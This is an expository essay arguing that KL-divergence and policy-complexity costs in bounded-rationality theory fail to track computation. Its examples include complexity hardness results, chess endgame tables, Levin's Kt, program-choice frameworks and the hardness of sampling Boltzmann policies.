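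### Hardness that nobody has proved

The counting argument, the time hierarchy theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem do not depend on unproven assumptions. Computer scientists believe that most of the hard problems people care about, such as scheduling, routing and breaking codes, take a long time to solve, but they have not proved it.

The best-known open question about this is whether P equals NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n³. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a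 proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but the number of possible groups is astronomical. A policy that correctly answers whether such a group exists has a KL of 1 bit from a default that gives yes and no equal probability. The claim that such policies take more than polynomial time as the network and the group grow is true only if P differs from NP.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon. There has been progress on related questions. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's proof of a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. If P turned out to equal NP, the problems in NP would no longer be examples of policies that are expensive to compute, but the unconditional examples would still hold.

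A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already failed. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced it in 1999. It was the hypothesis that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves this. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, gives its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as 2 to a power of order n log log n / √(log n). That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic released its own refutation, and by late November there was a simpler one, which Cook (2026) introduces in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Refuting the hypothesis also refutes the Strong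 Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stricter version about longer conditions, because the strong version implies the original.

Neither hypothesis can now be used to argue that a policy takes a lot of computation. Results that other researchers derived from them, such as lower bounds for finding groups of mutual friends, are now unproven, although they may still be true. The new algorithm doesn't apply to every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it doesn't improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

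In practice, the refutation changes very little for an agent. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the algorithm's settings that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a later Computational Complexity post, that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use. The refutation did change what computer scientists know about the running time of the 3-SAT policy, but the KL of that policy from an even default is still 1 bit.

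### Charging for the change and not for its discovery

A defender can reply that KL measures how much behaviour changes, not how hard it is to discover which change to make. The calculation with ε makes this precise by showing how visible the change is. An observer who knows all the right answers could try to tell whether an agent is following the policy or tossing a coin. Each decision made under the policy gives the observer, on average, as many bits of evidence as the KL. At 0.0003 bits per decision, the observer needs about 23,000 decisions to collect 6.6 bits, which corresponds to odds of 100 to 1.

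This is a sensible thing to measure, but the founders of the approach, Ortega and colleagues, set out to measure deliberation, which they describe as a search for a better action. If KL leaves out the work of finding that action, it doesn't measure deliberation in their sense.

The policies here also don't fit the reply's assumption that discovery happens once and the agent needs little computation afterwards. A sailor with a tide table does fit it, but executing one of these policies takes the 10²⁸ gates again for each new state, even after someone has specified the policy completely. The defender could count every answer as a new discovery, but then KL measures neither the computation needed to find the policy nor the computation needed to execute it.

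Information theory doesn't measure this work because the state already determines the right answer. Given the state, the answer has zero entropy, and an agent with unlimited computing power would learn nothing by calculating it. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that considering the resources a computation needs helps clarify the problem of logical omniscience, and that efficiency is more than a practical detail even after we know that something is computable. A KL penalty limits how much the agent's actions can depend on the state, but it doesn't penalize the computation needed to draw conclusions from the state.

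The inverse temperature β is supposed to summarize every limit on deliberation in one number, but the cost KL/β can track computation only if the modeller sets β by the difficulty of each question beforehand. If β is fixed and a right answer is worth 1, the Boltzmann policy is right with probability e^β/(1 + e^β) on every yes-or-no question, whether the question is if a number is even or if a program ever stops. To predict more mistakes on harder questions, the modeller has to lower β for them. Take the rule about an even number of ones and a typical table of answers, both with 100-bit states and a KL of 1 bit. For KL/β to match the number of gates each one needs, their values of β would have to differ by a factor of about 10²⁶.

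## Does the same policy cost the same however it is computed?

KL divergence depends only on the policy and the default, so it is the same for every program that implements a given policy, even if one program runs in a microsecond and another takes a year. KL therefore can't, in general, equal the amount of computation an implementation uses, and neither can policy complexity or any other number calculated from the probabilities alone.

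Someone who accepts this could still claim that KL equals the computational cost of the policy's most efficient implementation. This minimum depends only on the policy, because it is taken over every program that implements it. Whether the claim is true depends on how the minimum varies from one policy to another.

### The cheapest program for a policy

The claim has to specify a resource, because the program that uses the least of one resource may use a lot of another. For example, the table for the policy that reads thirty switches is fast but enormous.

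If the resource is running time, the minimum doesn't always exist. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for some yes-or-no questions that programs can answer, every program has an alternative that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. That alternative has a much faster alternative too, and so on. A policy that answers such a question has a KL of 1 bit from a default that gives yes and no equal probability, but there is no fastest program for it.

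Storage always has a minimum, because program lengths are whole numbers. To compare it with KL, suppose the state is a string of 20 bits, all 2²⁰ states (about a million) are equally likely, and the default policy is uniform over four actions. One policy uses the last two bits of the state as the number of the action, which takes a few bytes of code. Another reads the action from a table that someone filled by tossing two coins for each entry. The table has 2²⁰ entries of two bits each, so it takes up 2,097,152 bits, or 262 kilobytes. Compression doesn't help, since fewer than one such table in 2¹⁰⁰ has a program more than 100 bits shorter than the table itself.

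Both policies have a KL of 2 bits in every state. Using a default learned from the agent's own behaviour hardly changes this. The two-bit rule takes each action in exactly a quarter of the states, so its policy complexity is exactly 2 bits. In the random table, each action appears within a few hundred of 262,144 times, so the policy complexity is about two millionths of a bit below 2 bits.

This is because KL ignores which state is which. Shuffling the entries of the table leaves the policy complexity the same, since each action occurs as often as before. But shuffling the entries of the two-bit rule almost always destroys its pattern, so the result can only be stored as a table. About 2 to the power 2,097,122 different tables give each action exactly a quarter of the states. They all have a policy complexity of exactly 2 bits, but hardly any of them can be computed by a short program. So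 no formula, proportional or not, can convert KL into the correct amount of storage for both the two-bit rule and a typical shuffled version of it.

### Chess endgames

Chess programs use large amounts of storage to save computing time. An endgame table records the result of perfect play for every position with a given small number of pieces. Its builders work backwards from checkmate, marking the positions from which a player can force it in one move, then in two, and so on. A program with the table plays these positions perfectly by looking up the position each legal move leads to and choosing the move with the best result.

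The complete Syzygy tables for seven pieces appeared in 2018. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, gives their size as 18.4 terabytes for about 424 trillion positions. Building them took five months on two machines, one with 384 threads and more than a terabyte of working memory. An earlier set of tables covers nearly the same positions but takes up 140 terabytes, and Chessdom reports that building it took six months on the Lomonosov supercomputer in Moscow.

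The KL of the moves does not depend on these figures. If the default is uniform over the legal moves, choosing one of 16 moves has a KL of 4 bits, and choosing one of 32 has a KL of 5 bits. The Lomonosov tables count the moves to checkmate, and the Syzygy tables count the moves to the next capture, pawn move or checkmate, so the two sets sometimes lead to different moves. But a program that picks a single move has the same KL with either set, although one set is more than seven times the size of the other.

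Adding a piece also affects storage and KL very differently. In the forum thread *7-men Syzygy attempt*, Bojun Guo, who built the seven-piece Syzygy tables, lists 151 gigabytes for all endings with up to six pieces and 17 terabytes for those with seven. The seventh piece multiplies the storage by more than a hundred, but if it doubles the number of legal moves, it adds 1 bit to the KL.

The tables use 0.35 bits of storage per position, less than the KL of a typical move. That is enough because they store results and distances instead of moves, and the program works out the move by comparing positions. So KL isn't a lower bound on the storage per position either.

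Lichess' article *Op1* describes how a server queries newer tables for eight pieces. These tables take up 63 tebibytes and cover the positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, including about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. For each legal move, the server guesses which side is winning in the resulting position and looks it up. If the guess is wrong or the position is a draw, it needs a second lookup. For each lookup, it calculates an index, searches a header for the right compressed block, reads the block and unpacks it up to the entry. A position with 16 legal moves therefore takes 16 to 32 lookups if all the resulting positions are in these tables.

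The alternative is to calculate the answer when the position comes up. FinalGen, a program that Pedro Pérez Romero wrote in 2012, does this by building a new table for each position, for endings in which each side has one piece besides its king and pawns. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move that would have drawn, a bishop move into the corner. According to Lichess, FinalGen was the first program that could solve this position, and a few lookups in the eight-piece tables now give the same answer. A player that makes this move every time has the same KL from any given default, whether the move comes from FinalGen or from the tables.

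### Storage and bits per decision

Some work on policy complexity distinguishes it from the computation needed to find the policy. One psychological account of habit, which explains repeated actions as a way to keep policy complexity low, gives driving routes as an example. The shortest route between two distant cities may take a long calculation to find but consist mostly of staying on one highway, which would give it high computational complexity and low policy complexity. A short trip across Boston may be the reverse, easy to plan but full of turns.

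Policy complexity does not measure the time it takes to find a policy. A driver who goes straight on at nearly every junction has a policy complexity close to zero, however long the planning took. If the driver can go left, right or straight on, even the most winding route has a policy complexity of at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per junction.

The same account treats policy complexity as a measure of memory instead. An agent has to store its policy as some kind of program, and a longer program takes up more memory. Other researchers had called lookup tables cheap because using them takes little thought. The account replies that a table needs many bits and therefore has high policy complexity. It is right that a large table needs a lot of storage, but high policy complexity doesn't follow. Four policies for the million states of the earlier example show why:

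| Policy | Size as a plain table | Approximate length of the shortest program | Policy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 262 kilobytes | a few bytes | 0 bits |
| The last two bits of the state | 262 kilobytes | a few bytes | 2 bits |
| The first action in 99% of states, the others scattered at random | 262 kilobytes | 13 kilobytes | 0.1 bits |
| A random action in every state | 262 kilobytes | 262 kilobytes | 2 bits |

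A plain table takes up the same space whatever its entries are, so its size doesn't depend on policy complexity. The length of the shortest program doesn't necessarily increase with policy complexity either. The two-bit rule has twenty times the policy complexity of the policy with scattered exceptions, but its shortest program is thousands of times shorter.

The account conflates two quantities measured in bits. Storage is a total for the whole policy, and for a typical table it grows in proportion to the number of states. Policy complexity is an average per decision, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. With 2⁴⁰ states instead of 2²⁰, a random table would take 275 gigabytes, but its policy complexity would still be 2 bits. The limit per decision comes from Shannon's coding theorem, which covers the number of bits in a message but not the code book that sender and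 receiver both have to store.

The two quantities are still related. If the policy is deterministic and all states are equally likely, data compression can shrink its table to about the number of states times the policy complexity, by giving shorter codes to more frequent actions. In the third row, this is 2²⁰ times 0.097 bits, or about 13 kilobytes. For a fixed number of states, reducing policy complexity therefore lowers an upper limit on storage. Most policies with a given policy complexity come close to that limit, although the two-bit rule is far below it. To use the limit as a computational cost, a theory would have to multiply policy complexity by the number of states, which the KL formula doesn't contain. It would also have to give rare states the same weight as common ones, since their table entries take up as much space.

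The same confusion occurs in more recent work. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues define the complexity of a task as the smallest number of bits about the state that an agent must retain, on average, to behave optimally. An agent that has to move left in some states and right in others needs up to 1 bit. They say this definition fits intuition, because chess is challenging for its "countless positions", while a few patterns of action are enough for tic-tac-toe.

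But the number of positions has little effect on the number of bits. A chess move consists of a starting square, a destination and sometimes a promotion, which gives 1,968 possible moves. If the optimal policy picks one move in every position, the complexity of chess is below 11 bits. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, so its complexity is at most 3.2 bits. A tic-tac-toe grid can be filled in fewer than 20,000 ways, whereas chess has 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions with just eight pieces, according to Lichess.

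Turner and colleagues also appeal to the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs with more working memory can solve more problems. But their limit applies to the bits an agent retains about the state, not to the working memory a program uses to find the answer.

### Choosing a program instead of a policy

If costs belong to programs, a theory of bounded agents can compare programs directly, as *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) does. The paper distinguishes the agent function, which gives an action for every history of observations, from the agent program, which runs on a particular machine and produces the actions. For many agent functions, no program on that machine produces each action in time. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program for its machine has higher expected utility in the same environment.

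In this approach, delay affects utility through its consequences, without a separate penalty for computation. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would eventually find the perfect move, but under tournament rules it would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected result. So bounded optimality is always achievable, unlike perfect play. Since a designer chooses the program, the agent doesn't have to weigh the time its own thinking takes, which would lead to the infinite regress.

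They work through an agent with three decision procedures, whose answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is at six seconds, the agent should use the five-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure is still better, with an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure is better, with an expected value of 0.46 compared with 0.38 for the middle one.

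The best program thus depends on the machine, and Russell and Subramanian call their criterion a "machine-dependent standard of rationality". The KL of each procedure's answers is the same on both machines. A modeller who uses KL can represent the faster machine with a higher inverse temperature, but the theory does not determine how much higher.

This dependence on the machine is a disadvantage. A psychologist can estimate policy complexity from a record of states and choices alone, but would need to know what machine the brain is to find a bounded-optimal program. There is also no general formula for the best program. Russell and Subramanian prove their results for simple programs that run a fixed list of procedures in order. They reduce the dependence on the machine with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant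 factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

### Games in which thinking costs something

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player in a game chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a program. The player's utility depends on the actions and on a complexity number assigned to each machine and input. This number can represent running time, memory, program length or the use of random bits, so it can differ between two machines that implement the same policy.

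Their opening example is a one-player game in which the player sees a random odd n-bit number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. The calculation is worth doing for small numbers, but for large enough numbers it costs more than the extra dollar, and the player should decline.

KL gives no reason to decline. With a uniform default over the three options, declining every time has a KL of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and so does always giving the right answer, whatever the size of the number. With a learned default, declining every time has a policy complexity of zero, and the policy complexity of always being right depends on how common primes are. Primes become rarer as numbers get longer. About 3% of odd 100-bit numbers are prime, which gives a policy complexity of 0.19 bits. For 1,000-bit numbers,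 about 0.3% are prime, and the policy complexity falls to 0.03 bits, even though a standard test for primes takes about a thousand times longer with schoolbook arithmetic.

Penalizing memory use can also explain cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Halpern and Pass consider a game with a fixed number of rounds, where each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation and a player who defects against a cooperator receives 5. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The best response to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 2 units more than cooperating throughout.

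This requires a counter, which needs six bits of memory for 50 rounds, while tit for tat has to remember only one move. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value each round, the gain at the end of 50 rounds is worth about 0.01 at the start. If the extra memory reduces the player's payoff by more than that, the player should stay with tit for tat. Relative to a default that chooses each move with equal probability, both strategies have a KL of 1 bit per round, so a KL penalty can't explain the choice between them.

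If players' payoffs depend on the programs they use to choose their moves, a game may have no Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that always making the same choice lowers a player's payoff by 1 unit and randomising lowers it by 2. A player who randomises can then gain at least 1 unit by switching to whichever fixed choice does best against the opponent. If neither player randomises, at least one of them can gain by switching to a different fixed choice.

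A KL charge avoids this because it is convex, so mixing two policies never costs more than the average of their separate costs. When a convex cost is subtracted from expected utility, a search can't get stuck on a lower peak, and with KL the maximum is unique and given by the Boltzmann formula. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform default, randomising evenly has a KL of zero, and both players doing so is an equilibrium. The costs of programs are generally not convex. Playing only rock or only paper costs 1, but mixing them costs 2, because the player also has to generate the randomness.

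The convenience of KL isn't evidence that it describes the cost correctly. Halpern and Pass point out that people find it difficult to behave randomly and that champions at rock-paper-scissors don't randomise evenly. A theory in which randomising evenly costs nothing has to explain this another way. Their framework has equilibria again if randomising costs nothing, but that assumption removes the cost they used to explain the players' behaviour.

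Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their framework can make any computable strategy the best choice if every alternative is assigned a high enough cost. Its explanations are therefore only as good as the reasons for the assigned costs, just as explanations based on KL depend on the choice of default and inverse temperature. The framework also counts the cost of running a machine but not the cost of finding out which machine is best. Halpern and Pass consider this appropriate for players with enough experience of the game, so their cost, like policy complexity, leaves out any earlier learning.

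### Program length plus the logarithm of running time

Both of these frameworks leave it to the modeller to say how much a unit of time is worth in units of memory. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that fixes the exchange rate. Description length alone doesn't take time into account, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that both it and Shannon's information assume observers with unlimited computing power. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, defines the complexity of an output x, given an input y, as

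Kt(x|y) = min over programs p of (length of p + log of p's running time),

where p has to turn y into x. With logarithms to base 2, one extra bit of program counts as much as a doubling of the running time.

This exchange rate comes from the time needed to search for a program. Suppose an agent runs all programs in parallel and gives each ℓ-bit program a fraction 2⁻ℓ of the total time. A 30-bit program that needs 2²⁰ steps then finishes after about 2⁵⁰ steps of the search, and the base-2 logarithm of 2⁵⁰ is 30 + 20. Levin shows that searching in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time needed to find an answer without knowing in advance which program produces it. This is closer than KL to what the founders of the KL approach describe as deliberation.

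The two policies with a million states have very different Kt. A program of perhaps 100 bits can print the two-bit rule's whole table in a few million steps, so the table's Kt is a little over 120 bits. A typical random table has a Kt of about 2.1 million bits, nearly all of it from program length.

Kt reflects the computation, though, only because it applies to the whole policy, so one program has to handle every state. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) shows that the Kt of any string is at most its length plus the logarithm of its length and a constant, because a program can simply contain the string and print it. The Kt of a single yes-or-no answer is therefore never more than a constant, however hard the question. Halpern and Pass encounter the same problem in the game with primes, where the best machine for one particular number just prints the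 right answer.

Levin's Kt also weighs storage against time in a way that doesn't suit an agent with many decisions to make. A program that builds the seven-piece chess tables might take 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. The five months of computation amount to at most about 10²⁰ steps, which add only 66 bits to its Kt. The finished tables take about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so rebuilding them for every move has a far lower Kt than storing them. That ranking is reasonable for an agent that needs a single answer and has to find the program first, but not for a chess site that answers millions of queries.

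Levin's measure depends less on the machine than bounded optimality does. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes that a universal machine, which can run any program written for another machine, may multiply a running time of t by a factor of order log t. For 10²⁰ steps, this adds about 6 bits to Kt, plus a constant that includes the length of the translation program. The constant doesn't matter for a random table of two million bits, but it may be larger than the KL of a typical decision. Unlike description length, Levin's measure is computable, although computing it generally involves trying a very large number of programs. Like the other penalties on programs, it doesn't lead to a closed-form policy.

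In one sense, Kt is itself a KL divergence. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) describes Levin's complexity as a relative entropy, another name for KL, to within a constant. The default here is a distribution that gives a program less weight the longer it is and the longer it takes to run. The construction also works for other resources, such as the maximum memory a program uses. KL can therefore track computation if the default already assigns probabilities according to how much computation programs use. But writing down such a default requires knowing the running times, and a uniform default or one learned from behaviour doesn't contain them.

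## How hard is it to compute the KL-optimal policy itself?

If KL divergence is the cost of a decision, the Boltzmann policy is optimal. Its formula is short, but the work needed to use it depends on what the agent has to do. Finding the exact probability of an action requires computing the partition function, while acting only requires sampling one action from the policy. A perfectly rational agent instead searches for the best action. The founders of the theory wanted to spare a bounded agent this search, but in some problems it is the easiest of the three tasks.

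### Assigning workers to jobs

Suppose a manager has to assign n workers to n jobs, one worker per job. A table lists the value of each worker in each job, and the utility of an assignment is the sum of its n values. There are n! possible assignments, so a policy that always chooses the best one has a KL divergence of log₂ n! bits from a uniform default. For 20 workers, there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, and the divergence is 61 bits.

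The manager doesn't have to check every assignment. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method since the 1950s, gives each job a number and adjusts these numbers until every worker can have a different job that is the best for them after subtracting its number. The resulting assignment must be the best one, because the numbers add up to the same total in every assignment and no worker could do better after the subtraction. Modern versions take about n³ steps for n workers, which is 8,000 steps for 20 workers and a million for 100. With 100 workers, the KL is 525 bits.

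A case with three workers is small enough to write out in full:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Let the inverse temperature be ln 2, so that each extra unit of utility doubles an assignment's weight exp(βU):

| Jobs of A, B and C | Utility | Weight | Boltzmann probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 32 | 1/2 |
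| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/32 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/32 |

The KL of the Boltzmann policy is 0.65 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for always choosing the best assignment. We got the probabilities in the last column by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, 64. With more workers, computing this sum is the difficult part.

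### The partition function is a permanent

Let aᵢⱼ be exp(β times the value of worker i in job j). The weight of an assignment is then the product of its n entries, and the sum over all assignments is

perm(A) = Σ_σ a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n),

where σ runs over all n! ways to match workers with jobs. Mathematicians call this sum the permanent of the matrix. With a uniform default, the partition function Z is perm(A)/n!.

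The permanent adds up the same products as the determinant, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. In the example, the determinant is 12 and the permanent is 64. Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one row from another, finds a determinant in about n³ steps, but it doesn't work for permanents. Instead of computing all n! products separately, one can save some work by adding workers one at a time and recording, for each set of jobs, the total weight of all the ways to fill it. This takes about n·2ⁿ⁻¹ multiplications, which is 10 million for 20 workers but 6 × 10³¹ for 100.

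Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete, even if every entry in the matrix is 0 or 1. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this makes it as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than only deciding whether one exists. *Approximating permanents and hafnians* notes that an efficient method for computing permanents would prove that P equals NP.

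Valiant's result still applies to Boltzmann matrices, even though their entries are exponentials and so never zero. Suppose a worker-job pair has value 1 if the worker is suited to the job and 0 otherwise. If we choose the inverse temperature β so that e^β is a whole number B larger than n!, an assignment with k suitable pairs has weight Bᵏ. Z is the sum of these weights, and when we write it in base B, the digit in the Bⁿ place is the number of assignments in which every worker is suited to their job. This number is the permanent of the table of zeros and ones, so computing Z exactly is at least as hard as computing that permanent.

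Nobody has proved that #P problems take more than polynomial time. However, Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a related result, VP ≠ VNP, without any unproven assumption. The result concerns arithmetic circuits, which start from the matrix's entries and some constants, and can only add, multiply and reuse earlier results. VP is roughly the class of polynomials with polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Valiant had shown that the permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits compute it.

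Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2 to a power of order (log n)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but only slowly. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the bound would be n⁴ for a matrix with 2⁶⁴ rows. The bound also doesn't apply to programs that work on the digits of the numbers. Lance Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result leaves open whether an ordinary program could compute the permanent in polynomial time.

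An agent needs the partition function Z to compute the Boltzmann policy's net utility as well as its probabilities. The net utility is (1/β) log Z, which Ortega and colleagues describe as the value that the agent assigns to the whole decision problem. When an agent plans several steps ahead, Ortega and Braun use this quantity as the value of each later decision. The manager can find the best assignment and its value in about n³ steps, but computing the exact net utility of the bounded policy is #P-hard.

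### Drawing an assignment without the partition function

Ortega and colleagues recognise that calculating the partition function takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to very large sets of options. They argue that the agent doesn't need it, because acting optimally under the KL cost only requires one random sample from the Boltzmann policy. They say that any other way of choosing, such as taking the most probable action, violates the agent's information constraints. In the assignment problem with a uniform default, the most probable action is the best assignment, which is what the Hungarian algorithm finds. Under this theory, a bounded manager can't use that algorithm's answer and has to find a way to draw an assignment at random from the Boltzmann policy.

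The Metropolis method (1953) can do this without computing the partition function, Z. The manager starts from any assignment, picks two workers at random and considers swapping their jobs. If the swap doesn't lower utility, the manager makes it. If it lowers utility by d, the manager makes it with probability e^(−βd). Z doesn't appear in this rule because it cancels in the ratio of two Boltzmann probabilities.

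In the three-worker example, swapping the jobs of A and B in the best assignment lowers utility by 1, so the manager accepts this swap half the time. The manager always accepts the reverse swap. When the manager is in the best assignment with probability 1/2 and in the other with probability 1/4, the two swaps happen equally often, since ½ × ½ = ¼ × 1. The same balance holds for every pair of assignments that differ by one swap, so swapping leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged, and the manager's distribution approaches it from any starting point.

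This can take a long time. Suppose each of three workers is worth 2 in their current job, 3 in the next one and 0 in the one after that. The current assignment has a utility of 6, any swap lowers it to 5, and moving everyone to the next job would raise it to 9. At an inverse temperature of 20, the manager accepts a swap out of the current assignment about once in 485 million proposals, so comparing all six assignments would be much faster.

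*A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix* (Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, 2004) gives a better method, a randomised algorithm for any matrix without negative entries. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, estimates the permanent to within any chosen relative error.

With such estimates, the manager can draw an assignment one worker at a time. In the first example, the assignments that give A job 1 have a total weight of 32 + 8 = 40, so A should get job 1 with probability 40/64, or 5/8. Given that, B should get job 2 with probability 32/40, or 4/5, which leaves job 3 for C. This assignment therefore has probability 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2, as in the table. Each total is the product of the entries already chosen and the permanent of a smaller matrix, so the manager can estimate it. For 20 workers, this takes at most 210 estimates. If each is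 within 0.05% of the true value, the probability of any assignment is off by at most about 2%.

The manager can sample almost exactly from the KL-optimal policy in polynomial time, even though computing its partition function exactly is #P-hard. An intractable partition function doesn't by itself make a policy hard to sample from.

### When drawing an action is hard too

In other problems, drawing from the Boltzmann policy is as hard as finding the best action. Suppose there are N options, the default is uniform, and all utilities are whole numbers. Every suboptimal option is then at least one unit worse than the best, so its probability is at most e^(−β) times that of the best option. If β is ln N + ln 100, this factor is 1/(100N). Fewer than N options are suboptimal, so their total probability is below 1%, and a single draw is optimal at least 99% of the time.

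This applies to 3-SAT if an option is a setting of the variables and its utility is the number of conditions it meets. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ options, and an inverse temperature of 74 is enough for one draw from the policy to almost certainly meet all the conditions, if any setting does. A polynomial-time method for drawing from any Boltzmann policy would therefore solve every problem in NP using coin tosses. This would mean NP = RP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some polynomial-time program with coin tosses never wrongly answers yes and misses a true yes at most half the time. Like P = NP, this is unproven, and most complexity theorists think it is false.

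Talwar (2019), in *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization*, shows that sampling from a Boltzmann policy can be NP-hard even when finding a best action is easy. The construction starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Talwar replaces each road with a chain of short stages and gives every stage two parallel lanes. A full round trip then has L stages with a choice of two lanes at each, so it becomes 2^L different loops of length L, and no loop can be longer. Talwar also adds a separate ring road of length L.

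An action is a set of lanes. Its utility is its length if it forms a single loop, and zero otherwise. The ring road is easy to find and no loop is longer, so it is a best action. At a high inverse temperature, the Boltzmann policy spreads nearly all its probability evenly over the longest loops. If a full round trip exists, the policy picks the ring road with probability less than 1 in 2^L. If none exists, it almost always picks the ring road. One draw is therefore almost always enough to tell whether a full round trip exists.

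The policy with the lower KL is the harder one to compute. When a full round trip exists, the Boltzmann policy spreads over more than 2^L loops, so its KL from the uniform default is at least about L bits lower than that of always choosing the ring road. The two policies have practically the same utility, so an agent penalized for KL should prefer the Boltzmann policy, even though sampling from it is NP-hard and always choosing the ring road takes almost no computation.

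Conversely, Talwar gives functions that are easy to sample from at low inverse temperatures but NP-hard to optimise even approximately. The paper also notes that the Exponential Time Hypothesis would turn the NP-hardness into an exponential lower bound. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so that bound no longer follows from it, but the NP-hardness doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

### A threshold at a fixed temperature

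In both hardness arguments above, the inverse temperature grows with the size of the problem, but for some problems drawing an action becomes hard even at a fixed and quite low inverse temperature. This matters because a defender could say that an agent whose inverse temperature keeps growing is hardly bounded, and that the theory is about agents at moderate temperatures.

Suppose a club has to choose a committee in which no two members have quarrelled, and nobody in the club has quarrelled with more than three others. The utility is the number of members, and the default is uniform over all permitted committees. Physicists call this Boltzmann policy the hard-core model. If nobody has quarrelled with more than d others, the threshold is at

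e^β = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d.

For d = 3 this is 4, so the threshold inverse temperature is ln 4, about 1.39. For any fixed β below it, a program can draw a committee from almost exactly the Boltzmann policy in polynomial time. Above it, no polynomial-time program can do so for every club, unless NP = RP. Sly proved the hardness just above the threshold in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2010), and Sly and Sun extended it to all larger β in *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs* (2012).

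For any given club, the KL of the Boltzmann policy rises smoothly with β, even at the threshold β = ln 4. Suppose the club draws its committee by Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly picks a person at random. That person stays off the committee if anyone they have quarrelled with is on it, and otherwise joins with probability e^β/(1 + e^β), which is 80% at the threshold. In *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition*, Ju, Liu and Yin (2026) calculate that the number of steps on the worst networks is exponential in nδ²/d, up to a polynomial factor, when e^β is above its threshold by a small fraction δ.

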